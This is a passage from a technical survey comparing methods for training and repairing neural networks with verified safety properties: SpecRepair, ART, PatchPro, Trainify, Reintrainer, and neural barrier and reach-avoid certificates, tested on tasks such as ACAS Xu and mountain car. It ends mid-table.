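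Bauer-Marquart and colleagues got much better results from counterexamples. Their tool, SpecRepair, differs from the weak version in three ways:

- It uses a global optimiser to look for the input with the worst violation, rather than accepting any violation.
- It adds the size of the violation to the training loss, and doubles the weight of any counterexample that survives retraining.
- It calls a verifier only when the optimiser can't find any more counterexamples, so it usually needs just one verification.

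SpecRepair produced verified networks in 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. It reached the three-hour time limit on six, and the verifier could not decide the other two. The median accuracy of the repaired networks was 99.5%, and the median running time was 573 seconds.

ART therefore looks more reliable and faster, while SpecRepair changes less of the original network's behaviour. But the results are not directly comparable. SpecRepair ran on a CPU and ART on a GPU. Nearly all of SpecRepair's cases involved only property 2, whereas ART had to satisfy all of a network's properties at once. SpecRepair's accuracy figure also leaves out its failures. Still, SpecRepair's results are good enough to reject the claim that counterexample training doesn't work on ACAS Xu.

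In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) compute the exact set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, rather than individual counterexamples. They add examples from this set to the training data and repeat until the set is empty. They report that this repaired every network they tried, including an aircraft collision avoidance network whose training data they had, with negligible loss of performance. They also argue that loose bounds over large input regions can make the worst-case loss so inaccurate that training on it reduces the network's accuracy. ART's results without splitting are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues' exact calculation may have to handle up to 2³⁰⁰ sets for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, so they filter out sets that cannot contain a violation.

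Counterexample methods need a verifier that can check the finished network. For networks of this size, verification was already fairly fast in 2019, and the hard part was finding weights that satisfied the properties. In the experiments for the ART draft, ReluVal took between 1.6 and 4.1 seconds on each of eight ordinarily trained networks, proving two of them safe and rejecting the other six.

### Later tests of ART

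*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses ART as a baseline for its own tool, PatchPro, on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2. For each network, it measures how many known counterexamples each tool corrected and how often the repaired network's advice differed from the original's on 5,000 other inputs.

| Tool | Counterexamples corrected | Other advice changed | Time (seconds) |
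|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 88.8% | 4.2 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 85.1% | 540.9 |
| CARE | 95.8% | 13.4% | 20.0 |

ART also corrected all 5,000 counterexamples in a set that the tools had not seen. The 5.2% is close to the 3.9% disagreement that Lin and colleagues measured on the unsafe networks, so an independent test roughly confirms their accuracy figures.

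ART changed between 3.9% and 9.9% of the advice on networks for the five shortest times to loss of vertical separation, but at most 3.3% on 15 of the 16 networks for the four longest times. With plenty of time left, "clear of conflict" is probably the right advice for most inputs, so retraining has less to damage.

PatchPro borrows much of its method from ART. It trains with DeepPoly bounds, bisects the pieces with the largest losses, and uses ART's scoring rule to choose which input to cut. Unlike ART, it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a second network, the patch. It adds the patch's outputs to the original scores only when the input lies inside the property's box. Inputs outside the box get the same advice as before, so this design almost guarantees a score of 0.0%.

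PatchPro uses the same kind of bounds and the same splitting rule as ART, so these cannot fully explain ART's accuracy loss. The comparison suggests that part of the loss arises because ART has to fix a tiny region by changing weights that also determine the advice everywhere else. PatchPro's precision requires a patch as large as the original network and a check on every input.

ART did much worse on images. Chi and colleagues used each tool to make MNIST digit classifiers robust around sets of 50 to 1,000 images. ART ran out of time or memory in six settings, and in 38 of the 39 it completed, it corrected at most 24% of the adversarial images. Test accuracy fell by 86 to 89 percentage points, to roughly 10%. A network that gives the same digit for every image would score about 10%, so ART had almost certainly produced networks like this.

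The number of inputs is part of the reason. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If 50 images share 5,000 pieces, each image gets 100 on average, which is not enough for seven full levels of bisection. If the splitting were even, each piece would still have the full range on at least 777 pixels, so splitting would hardly tighten the bounds.

But PatchPro repaired every adversarial image in the same test, using the same bounds and splitting rule. Each of its patches only has to be correct in the region around one image, and that image's correct class is given. A patch can therefore succeed by adding a large constant to that class's score, which makes the margin large enough for a proof even if the bounds are loose. ART has to find one set of weights that works in the regions around all the images and still recognises other digits. High dimension makes refinement ineffective, but a proof is still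 possible if the network can reach a margin large enough to offset the loose bounds.

Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks each input as it arrives and reorders the network's scores if they violate a property, so they need neither bounds nor splitting. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the properties allow it. Every output is guaranteed to be safe if the properties can be satisfied, whatever the weights are. The layer can handle all ten ACAS Xu properties except property 1, which limits a score's value rather than its rank.

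Lin and colleagues object that methods of this kind inevitably slow the network down. That is true, but Leino and colleagues measured a delay of only 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds on their three benchmarks, which is unlikely to matter for an aircraft. Leino and colleagues object in turn that ART's training may never converge. For simple rules about the ranking of advisories, the extra layer seems the better engineering choice. ACAS Xu is useful mainly for testing whether training can establish a property, and less as a case where only training can do so.

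### The car collision data set

In their second test, Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict whether two cars on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the cars' distances, speeds and directions. The data set comes with 500 properties, each specifying a safety margin around one data point. The properties are therefore local, but a single network has to satisfy all of them.

ART trained a network with three hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 neurons for 100 epochs, with these results:

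| Network | Properties satisfied | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network from the data set | 328 | 99.87% | not given |
| ART without splitting | 420 | 86.3% | 419 seconds |
| ART with splitting | 481 | 96.83% | 583 seconds |

Splitting helped much more here than on most ACAS Xu networks. With it, ART certified 61 more properties and accuracy rose by 10.5 points. Because the network must satisfy properties on 500 separate boxes, it is harder to compensate for loose bounds with larger margins.

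The error rate rose from 0.13% for the original network to 3.17%, about 24 times as high. Lin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but the increase in errors is substantial. Whether 153 more satisfied properties justify it depends on how the car uses the predictions.

The ART figures are also minimums, since the network may satisfy some of the 19 unproved properties. Some of the 80 properties left unproved without splitting may also hold, so some of the 61 additional properties proved with splitting may have been true without it.

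### Finding out why 19 properties failed

Lin and colleagues say that ART converged to a local minimum, where no small change to the weights helps, although better weights exist elsewhere. That is plausible, but there are at least three other explanations: the bounds may have been too loose, some requirements may conflict, or the network may be too small. Lin and colleagues do not report tests that would distinguish between these explanations.

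Loose bounds are the easiest problem to check for. After training, one can freeze the weights and keep splitting the 19 boxes. The computed worst violation then converges to the true one with either DeepPoly or intervals, although the trend over several splits matters more than the result of any single split.

Here is an example for two failed properties, using invented numbers that assume the gap halves whenever every side of every piece halves.

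| Width of the pieces | Computed violation, property A | Computed violation, property B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Quarter | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Doubling the latest value and subtracting the previous one gives an estimate of the limit. For property A, this is 2 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the network really violates the property and splitting cannot prove it. For property B, the estimate is 2 × 0.00 − 0.10 = −0.10, so the network satisfies the property with a margin of 0.10. One more halving would lower the computed violation to −0.05 and prove the property.

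The calculation has to use the violation, not the correctness loss, because the loss stops at zero and so doesn't show the margin by which the property holds. Real gaps don't shrink this regularly, so the estimate is only a guide. If the true worst violation is exactly zero, splitting might never show whether the property holds.

Halving each of the six input ranges once splits a box into 64 pieces, and halving them twice gives 4,096. A branch-and-bound verifier would usually need far fewer pieces. All 19 cases should be manageable because the boxes are small and there are only 228 hidden neurons.

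Even if this shows that some of the violations are real, loose bounds may have contributed to them by giving the wrong gradient during training. To test this, one can resume training from the final weights with much finer pieces in the failed boxes. If the violations disappear, the earlier pieces were too large to guide training properly.

It is also easy to check all 124,750 pairs of boxes for conflicting requirements. Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap on all six inputs. If one property requires "collision" and the other "no collision" in the overlap, no network can satisfy both. Boxes with opposite requirements can also cause problems when they are very close but don't overlap, because the network's output has to change sharply between them.

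A property can also conflict with the training labels, for example if a failed box contains a data point with the opposite label. To test for this, one can train on the 500 properties without the accuracy loss. If this succeeds, the properties are compatible with each other and the network is large enough to satisfy them all, so the failure comes from combining them with the data.

If training on the properties alone also fails, repeating it from several random starting points can help identify the cause. Failures that differ from run to run suggest local minima, while the same failures every time suggest that the properties conflict or the network is too small. Training a larger network can help tell these last two causes apart. But larger networks are also often easier to train, so success with one doesn't prove that the original was too small. A single successful run with the original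 size would prove that it was large enough.

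## Trainify: controllers trained on cells of the state space

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the input to its next decision, so its most important requirements are about whole runs, such as that the pole never falls over or that the car eventually reaches the hilltop. ART's bounds can't establish such requirements on their own, because they cover only one evaluation of the network.

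*Trainify*, a 2022 paper by Jin, Tian and colleagues, proposed a different way to use a split region. It trains controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network observes the state of a system, such as a car's position and velocity, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Trainify divides the state space into boxes, usually called cells in this setting, and gives the network the cell that contains the state instead of the state itself.

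### One action per cell

For a state with n variables, the network receives 2n inputs, which are the lower and upper limits of each variable in the state's cell. In the mountain car task, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 might lie in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network then receives the four numbers 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. Every other state in the cell produces the same four numbers and therefore the same action.

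Running the network once gives its output for the whole cell. This requires no interval or linear bounds, so the network adds nothing to the bound gap, whatever its size or activation functions. The remaining uncertainty is where the action takes the system.

### The training loop

Trainify needs to know the system's dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the current state and action. It works as follows.

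1. Divide the state space into an even grid of coarse cells.
2. Train the network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, looking up the current cell at every step. The action applies to the actual state.
3. Starting from the initial cell, compute a box that encloses every state the cell's action can lead to. Each cell that overlaps this box is a successor. Repeat for the successors until no new cells appear.
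4. Pass the resulting finite transition system to a model checker, which tests a property on every path through it.
5. If the property holds, stop. Otherwise, split the cells that the model checker returns as counterexamples and go back to step 2.

Jin and colleagues write the properties in ACTL, a temporal logic that can express "on every path, always" and "on every path, eventually". It cannot require that some path has a given property. This matters for soundness because the transition system usually contains extra paths as well as all the real ones, and an extra path could have the property when no real path does.

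The extra paths have two main causes. First, the true set of next states is often curved or slanted, so the box around it includes states that the action cannot produce. Jin and colleagues mention octagons as a tighter alternative that takes twice the effort. Second, the transition system records only which cells the box overlaps, so after each step every state in those cells counts as reachable.

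### A spurious counterexample and a real one

An invented example shows how the second cause produces a false alarm. Suppose a reactor is x degrees above its normal temperature. Each minute, x grows by 40% and the controller subtracts cooling c, so the next value is 1.4x − c. The starting value of x is between 0 and 2, and the property requires x to stay between 0 and 4.

With a single cell from 0 to 4, the controller must always use the same cooling. Any positive amount takes a reactor at 0 degrees below the lower limit. With no cooling, a reactor at 2 degrees rises to 2.8, 3.92 and then 5.49. The counterexample is real, because some actual run violates the property whatever amount of cooling the controller learns to use.

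Now split the cell at 2, and suppose that training chooses no cooling in the lower half and 1.5 degrees in the upper half.

| Cell | Cooling | Next value of x | Can the next value exceed 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2.8 | no |
| 2 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 4.1 | yes |

The model checker finds a path from the lower cell to the upper one and then above 4. This counterexample is spurious, meaning that no run can follow it. A reactor must be above 3.93 to exceed 4 at the next step, but none that starts between 0 and 2 ever gets above 2.8. The path combines a step that ends low in the upper cell with a step that starts near the top of that cell.

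Splitting the upper cell at 3 removes the problem without any change in cooling.

| Cell | Cooling | Next value of x | Can the next value exceed 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2.8 | no |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 2.7 | no |
| 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 to 4.1 | yes |

The last cell still leads above 4, but no path from the start enters it, so the model checker proves the property.

If the cooling above 2 degrees were only 0.5, a reactor starting at 1.95 would rise to 2.73, then 3.32, then 4.15. Splitting could not remove this violation unless the cooling also changed, but it would help because the network could then learn a different amount of cooling for each new cell.

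Trainify doesn't check which kind of counterexample it has found. That would require tracing the violation back to a particular initial state, which Jin and colleagues consider too difficult because the cells hide it. They split the cell in either case and accept some unnecessary rounds of training. Retraining can change the actions in cells that were already safe, so the loop could fix one violation and create another, and Jin and colleagues don't prove that it terminates.

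Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, refine a partition to verify a controller already trained on actual states. Their counterexamples can be spurious not only because of the dynamics but also because the network may output different actions within one cell. Trainify rules out this second cause because its controller takes the same action throughout a cell. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends the approach of Vinzent and colleagues to probabilistic safety, again without training the controller.

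### Which variables to split

To keep the number of cells down, Trainify splits only the variables that appear in the property. For the requirement that the car eventually passes position 0.45, it splits position but not velocity.

This rule can prevent a proof. The mountain car's next position is its current position plus its velocity, so from the cell above, with velocities from 0 to 0.02, the next position lies between 0 and 0.22. The velocity changes by at most 0.0035 per step, so the successor box overlaps the original cell, and the transition system contains a path on which the car stays there forever. However many times Trainify halves the position range, each resulting cell still overlaps its own successor box. Breaking the loop requires narrower velocity cells.

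Jin and colleagues use this cell to illustrate refinement. They did prove that the car reaches the hilltop, so if their tool follows the published rule, its starting grid must already have divided velocity finely.

For systems with many variables, Trainify can also merge all cells that agree on the variables in the property. This is sound, but it can discard essential information. The mountain car first rolls left to gain speed and then drives right, so it crosses some positions in both directions. Merging cells with different velocities makes the car appear able to turn back indefinitely, so the hilltop property fails.

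### The successor boxes must be large enough

The proof is sound only if each box contains every possible next state. Trainify finds the limits of the box by maximising and minimising each variable with SciPy, a scientific computing library. Standard numerical optimisers can stop at a local maximum, which would make the box too small, and the proof could then miss an unsafe transition. Simple dynamics and small cells make this less likely, but a guarantee would need certified bounds on the dynamics.

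The paper's worked example contains an error of this kind. For the cell above and a rightward action of 0.001, it gives next velocities from −0.0035 to 0.0165. The stated equation for the next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), where p is position and v is velocity, and it gives a range of about −0.0015 to 0.0189. The published box therefore omits velocities that the car can reach. This may be only a mistake in the text, since the tool computes its boxes separately.

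### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard problems: the mountain car, a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole (cartpole), two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2, and Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. For comparison, they trained ordinary controllers and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes bounds on the states a system can reach.

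Where the table shows two times, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one.

| Task | Property | Trainify, seconds per round | Verisig, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | eventually reaches the hilltop | 26.8 / 29.1 | 45.5 / 3,709 |
| Mountain car | is faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | 5.9 / 7.1 | not supported |
| Pendulum | stays within 90° of upright | 1.2 | not supported |
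| Cartpole | cart and pole stay within limits for n steps | 3,266 | not supported |
| B1 | eventually reaches the target | 89.0 / 66 | 4.6 / 28.2 |
| B1 | stays in the safe region | 5.3 / 3.8 | 4.6 / 28.2 |
| B2 | eventually reaches the target | 1.2 / 1.3 | inconclusive |
| B2 | stays in the safe region, at least until it reaches the target | 1.3 / 1.7 | not supported |
| Tora | stays within limits for n steps | 1,132 / 1,242 | 1,271 / 6,829 |

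Trainify proved the property in all 16 combinations of task, network and property. Verisig proved eight of the 16 for the ordinary controllers, but six of the eight it didn't prove involved properties it doesn't support. Simulation found violations by ordinary controllers in only three cases, one on cartpole and two on B2. Many of the ordinary controllers may therefore have satisfied their properties even where Verisig didn't prove it.

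The times support the claim that network size hardly affects how long Trainify takes. On the mountain car, enlarging the two hidden layers from 16 to 200 neurons each made Verisig about 80 times slower, while Trainify's time rose by 9%. Trainify's slowest tasks were cartpole and Tora, which have four state variables. The properties for these two tasks cover only a fixed number of steps, so they are weaker guarantees than properties that must always hold.

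Trainify's times are averages per round, whereas Verisig checks a finished controller once. To compare total times fairly, we would need the number of rounds, which Jin and colleagues don't report. They don't report the number of cells or splits either, so we can't tell from their results how much refinement each property needed.

Trainify's rewards were close to those of ordinary training. In ten comparisons, each averaged over 100 episodes, Trainify scored higher in four, the same in four and lower in two. The differences were at most four points. Both lower scores were on B2 (−29 against −26, and −27 against −24), where the ordinary controllers sometimes missed the target. Satisfying the property may have reduced the reward there.

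Jin and colleagues also added random noise to the observed states, at 200 levels with 20 repetitions each. As moderate noise increased, the reward fell more slowly for Trainify's controllers. A noisy state often stays in the same cell, so it produces the same action. In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang reports a proof that the probability of staying in the same cell rises with cell size. Refinement makes cells smaller, so it tends to reduce this benefit.

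### How many cells this takes

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, does report cell counts. The group trained controllers on a fixed grid and then checked them, without automatic refinement. They stopped each check after 10 million cells.

| Task | State variables | Cells visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle within 90° | 2 | 1,100 | 2 seconds | proved |
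| Mountain car, reaches the hilltop | 2 | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | proved |
| Cartpole, stays within limits | 4 | 10 million | 4.1 hours | stopped at the limit |
| Four cars in a platoon, no collision | 7 | 10 million | 6.0 hours | stopped at the limit |

The paper describes the last two properties as verified on part of the state space. This does not prove that they hold, because an unvisited cell might contain a violation. In the platoon task, the region of starting states alone contains 10 million cells at the widths used for training, which is the entire cell budget. Dividing the whole state space into 10 million cells would allow only ten divisions per variable.

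The pendulum and the mountain car have the same number of state variables here, but the mountain car needed over a thousand times as many cells. Its cells were only 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 wide in velocity. The full grid would have contained about 25 billion cells, so the proof was possible only because it checked just the reachable ones.

Fine cells didn't always prevent false alarms. The pendulum failed a second property, that a negative angle is always eventually followed by a non-negative angular velocity. Jin and colleagues blamed the over-approximation of the next states. Letting the mountain car's position deviate by 0.0001 at each step, to allow for disturbances, tripled the number of cells visited to 3.9 million.

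Trainify thus removes uncertainty about the network by restricting the controller to one constant action per cell. This restriction can make small cells necessary for good control, even without considering the proof. In the reactor example, an ordinary controller could hold any temperature steady by setting the cooling to 0.4x, whereas a controller with constant actions needs at least two cells just to keep the reactor safe. In the 2021 experiments, finer cells also improved the reward on the mountain car and cartpole, but made little difference on the pendulum.

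The trained controller is equivalent to a table with one action per cell. ACAS Xu's developers turned to networks because their table was too large, but a Trainify controller may not be compact even if its network is, because it also has to find the cell that contains the current state. On an even grid, it can do this by rounding. After uneven refinement, it uses a search tree that stores every cell.

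The approach suits large networks that control systems with few state variables. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) uses the same kind of training to compute tighter sets of reachable states while treating the network as a black box. Zhang says high-dimensional systems remain an open problem and suggests using shapes more sophisticated than boxes.

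### Reintrainer's objections

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) argue in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* that splitting cells is the wrong response to a violation, because a finer cell lets the network choose a better action but nothing in the reward discourages the bad one. Their system, Reintrainer, changes the reward and leaves the network and its inputs as they are.

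When a verifier rejects a property, Reintrainer searches for the strictest weaker version that holds. For example, if an output must be above 0 but the verifier can only prove that it is above −5, the gap between the two versions is 5. Reintrainer penalises violations more heavily when this gap is large and when the state lies deep inside the region where the property applies. It repeats training and verification until the original property holds.

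They compared the two systems on Trainify's six tasks, using one property per task. The Trainify column shows the results with Trainify's original training settings.

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101.9, proved | −103.8, violated | −103.8, violated |
| Cartpole | 500, proved | 500, violated | 500, violated |
| Pendulum | −132.9, proved | −328.9, proved | −142.9, proved |
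| B1 | −119.1, proved | −122.0, proved | −122.0, proved |
| B2 | −20.8, proved | −23.7, proved | −20.9, proved |
| Tora (both networks) | −50, proved | −50, violated | −50, violated |

Trainify satisfied the properties on the same tasks as ordinary training, which suggests that its refinement did not help here. But apart from the requirements that B1 and B2 eventually reach their targets, these properties differ from those in the Trainify paper. For instance, the mountain car property here restricts a single decision, by forbidding the car from accelerating left while moving right at high speed near the valley floor, whereas the paper's hilltop property concerns a whole run.

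A Trainify run completes only when the model checker proves its properties, so the violations must come from runs that stopped early, properties that were not part of the loop, or differences in how the tools encode the properties. The results don't show that Trainify reports false properties as proved.

On the pendulum, Trainify's paper reports a reward of −131, close to that of ordinary training, while Yang and colleagues measured −329. With a standard deviation of 190 over 100 episodes, the standard error is about 19, so variation between test episodes can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a different network, and training runs can vary a lot, so either could be responsible. On B2, both papers report a similar small loss of reward.

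Yang and colleagues claim that Reintrainer performed better in all cases, but the results on cartpole and Tora were exact ties, and its lead over ordinary training on B2 was negligible. Its clearest advantage is that it satisfied every property they tested.

They also object that Trainify restricts the network's structure and is slow to train. The restriction is modest, since only the input layer changes, although the controller also needs the cell lookup. They also complain that Trainify's properties are hard-coded rather than read from ACTL formulas, and *PV3 Trainify*, an entry in the ProVerB catalogue of verification tools, independently supports this. Hard-coding makes mistakes easier to make. Yang and colleagues found a wrongly encoded property in the published results of another tool, whiRL, and its developers confirmed the error.

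Reintrainer has to verify an ordinary network, so it lacks Trainify's main advantage. Each search for a weaker property can require several calls to a verifier, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is slow. They also expect reward penalties to work less well for complicated properties. Reintrainer therefore looks better suited to rules about individual actions on networks that existing verifiers can handle. Trainify remains attractive for large networks when the state has only two or three variables.

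## Barrier functions and stochastic certificates trained on refined grids

Trainify proves that a controller stays safe by following every path through its cells, so an over-estimate at one step carries over to the next. A barrier function is a function h of the state that is negative at every forbidden state and satisfies a condition, at every state, on how h changes as the system moves. A system that starts where h is positive then stays safe forever. The condition can be checked at each state separately, so there is no need to follow paths.

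This turns a requirement about unlimited time into the same kind of property as the ACAS Xu properties, which bounds and splitting can prove.

### The condition at a single state

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train a neural network h to be a barrier function. They start from a set of admissible states, such as those where a pendulum is within its angle and speed limits. Some admissible states are unsafe. A pendulum at the edge of its permitted range and swinging outwards will leave the range whatever the motor does. Training therefore has to find a smaller set, where h ≥ 0, in which the controller can always keep the system.

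It must satisfy two conditions:

- h(x) is negative at every inadmissible state.
- At every admissible state, some permitted control input makes the rate of change of h at least −γh(x), where γ is a positive constant.

The second condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. If the controller always chooses an input that satisfies this condition, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative. By the first condition, the system therefore never reaches an inadmissible state.

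Let q(x) be the highest achievable rate of change of h, plus γh(x). The second condition is then q(x) ≥ 0.

### Why the bounds need splitting

CROWN's bounds on h are enough to check the first condition. The second is harder to check because it involves the rate of change of h, which is the slope of h multiplied by the velocity of the state. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues bound h, its slope and the velocity separately on each box, then combine the worst values as if the three were independent. The result is sound but can be loose because all three depend on the same state, which is the dependency problem again.

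Suppose, for example, that a reactor is x degrees from its normal temperature and must stay within 2 degrees of it. Without control, x grows by 0.4x per minute, and the controller subtracts x per minute, so the velocity is −0.6x. Take h = 4 − x² and γ = 0.5. The slope of h is −2x, so q = 1.2x² + 0.5(4 − x²) = 2 + 0.7x². Since q is at least 2 for every x, the condition holds everywhere with a margin of 2.

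| Pieces | Lowest computed value of q |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −4.8 |
| two halves, split at 0 | 0 |
| four quarters | 1.2 |

Over the whole range, the calculation combines a slope of 4 with a velocity of −1.2, although no single temperature has both. After one split at zero, the slope and the velocity each keep the same sign throughout each half, which is enough for a proof.

The velocity bounds must also be sound, like Trainify's successor boxes. The paper suggests computing the bounds with Taylor models, which can enclose every value on the box, or by sampling, which cannot guarantee that every value is enclosed.

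### Verification during training

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues alternate between training the network and trying to verify it:

1. Train on a fixed set of randomly sampled states for 20 epochs.
2. Cover the state space with boxes that extend 0.2 from their centres in every direction, and compute the bounds on each.
3. Split every box on which a condition remains unproved, and repeat until the boxes extend no more than 0.005 from their centres.
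4. If every box is proved, stop. Otherwise, add the centre of each unproved box to the training set and return to step 1.

A box reaches the minimum size after every side has been halved six times. The pendulum has two state variables, so splitting its whole region this finely would produce about 1.6 million boxes. Their second system, a robot moving in a plane, has four state variables, and the same settings would produce about 42 billion boxes over its admissible range of positions and speeds. The verifier avoids most of these by splitting only unproved boxes, but Wang, Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with dimension.

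They tested the method on the pendulum with a network of 36 hidden neurons. After 200 epochs of ordinary training, a dense set of test points still revealed violations. With verification in the loop, the network passed after 240 epochs. They also checked each method's result on a grid of a million states:

| Method | Total time (seconds) | Test points in violation | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with splitting | 1,214 | 0% | yes |
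| Training with an exact constraint solver | 5,312 | 0.77% | no |
| NeuralCLBF, trained on samples | 585 | 0.0013% | no |
| Classical grid method, spacing 0.05 | 104 | 0.0064% | no |

NeuralCLBF's 0.0013% is 13 points in a million, so a test on 10,000 random states would probably have missed the problem. The classical method, which computes a table of values on a grid, was over ten times faster than training with splitting and found a larger safe set. With two state variables, the trained network's main advantage is the proof.

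The paper also reports that splitting took 0.004 seconds per counterexample, compared with 1.34 seconds for the constraint solver. These times are not directly comparable, because the solver returns states that violate a condition, while splitting returns the centres of unproved boxes, many of which may satisfy it.

The robot experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons as a safety filter during reinforcement learning. Whenever the learning controller chose an action that broke the barrier condition, the filter replaced it with the closest permitted action. The robot had no collisions during training with the filter and several without it, although the filter lowered the final reward. The paper gives verification results only for the pendulum, so the four-dimensional robot experiment provides test evidence rather than a proof. The guarantee also assumes that the controller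 adjusts its action continuously, whereas a computer does so at intervals.

### Certificates for systems with noise

If random disturbances affect the system, a controller often cannot rule out an accident, so the aim is to reach a target without an accident with probability at least p. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a non-negative function V of the state, and low values are good:

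- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.99, V starts at no more than 1 and would have to reach at least 100 before an accident, although it falls on average at every step. By a standard result in probability theory, a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. The system also can't run forever without reaching the target, because V would have to keep falling on average and it cannot go below zero. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%.

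Like the barrier condition, the third condition concerns one state at a time but gives a guarantee over unlimited time. It is harder to check because there is generally no formula for a network's average output over random noise. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes how to bound the expected value from above by splitting the range of the noise into cells, computing interval bounds on V in each cell, and combining them.

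### From a grid point to its cell

The verifier checks the third condition at the points of a grid and extends each result to the surrounding cell using Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

Let x̃ be a grid point, and let every state in its cell be within distance τ of it. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. Chatterjee and colleagues require

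E[V(next state from x̃)] < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Moving from x̃ to any other state x in the cell changes the controller's action by at most L_πτ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its value under V by at most L_V times that. The current value V(x) can also be lower than V(x̃) by up to L_Vτ. The two changes in V add up to at most τK, so if V falls by more than τK on average from x̃, it also falls on average from x.

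For example, if L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, then K = 10. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.1 on average at the grid point, even though the certificate requires only a tiny decrease.

The allowance τK contributes to the bound gap, and halving τ halves the allowance. But K depends on the steepest slopes anywhere in the state space, so the verifier uses the same K even in flat regions. Linear bounds, by contrast, adapt to each piece.

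Cells in this kind of grid must also become narrower as the number of coordinates grows, because the distance adds up the changes in all coordinates. If every state variable ranges over an interval of length 1 and τ = 0.01, a uniform grid needs 10,000 cells in two dimensions, about 3.4 million in three and 1.6 billion in four.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore start with a coarse grid and subdivide a cell only when its check fails. They stop if a grid point fails even with τ = 0, because the failure is then real and smaller cells cannot remove it. Trainify has no comparable test.

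### Reaching higher probabilities

Žikelić and colleagues verified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task. These are low for safety-critical uses, and higher probabilities are difficult to verify with this certificate. At p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe states. If the two sets are 1 apart, L_V must be at least 999,999, which requires an extremely fine grid.

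Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce this problem by training a network to represent U = log V. For the same probability, U only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The condition at a grid point becomes

log E[exp(U(next state from x̃))] < U_low(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V L_f(L_π + 1),

with L_V now the Lipschitz constant of U. U_low(x̃) is an interval lower bound on U over the cell, and it replaces the L_Vτ part of the old allowance because it is usually tighter.

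Using the logarithm makes the allowance proportional to V instead of fixed, so it is small where V is small. Moving within a cell changes the next value of U by at most τK, which multiplies the next value of V by at most e^(τK). In one of the paper's examples, V can rise to 10,000 but is only about 148 in the cell being checked. The direct condition would require the expected next value to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is never negative. The logarithmic condition only requires it to be below 145.5. To get the same limit from the direct condition, each side of the cell would have to be over 60 times shorter, which means more than 3,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

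The second improvement by Badings and colleagues is a tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the largest possible amplification of each layer, which overestimates the constant when the neurons that react most strongly in one layer have little influence on the next. They instead weight each neuron by its influence on later layers. They also use the fact that ReLU(t) is the average of t and |t|, which lets them multiply some weight matrices together before measuring the size of the product. On a small example network, the two techniques together reduce the bound from 10 to 4. Checking the network's slopes by hand shows that 4 is the exact constant.

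They tested each improvement separately on four tasks with two state variables. The table shows the highest probability each version verified in at least eight of ten runs, limited to 30 minutes each. They tried probabilities up to 99.9999%.

| Task | Neither | Tighter constants only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
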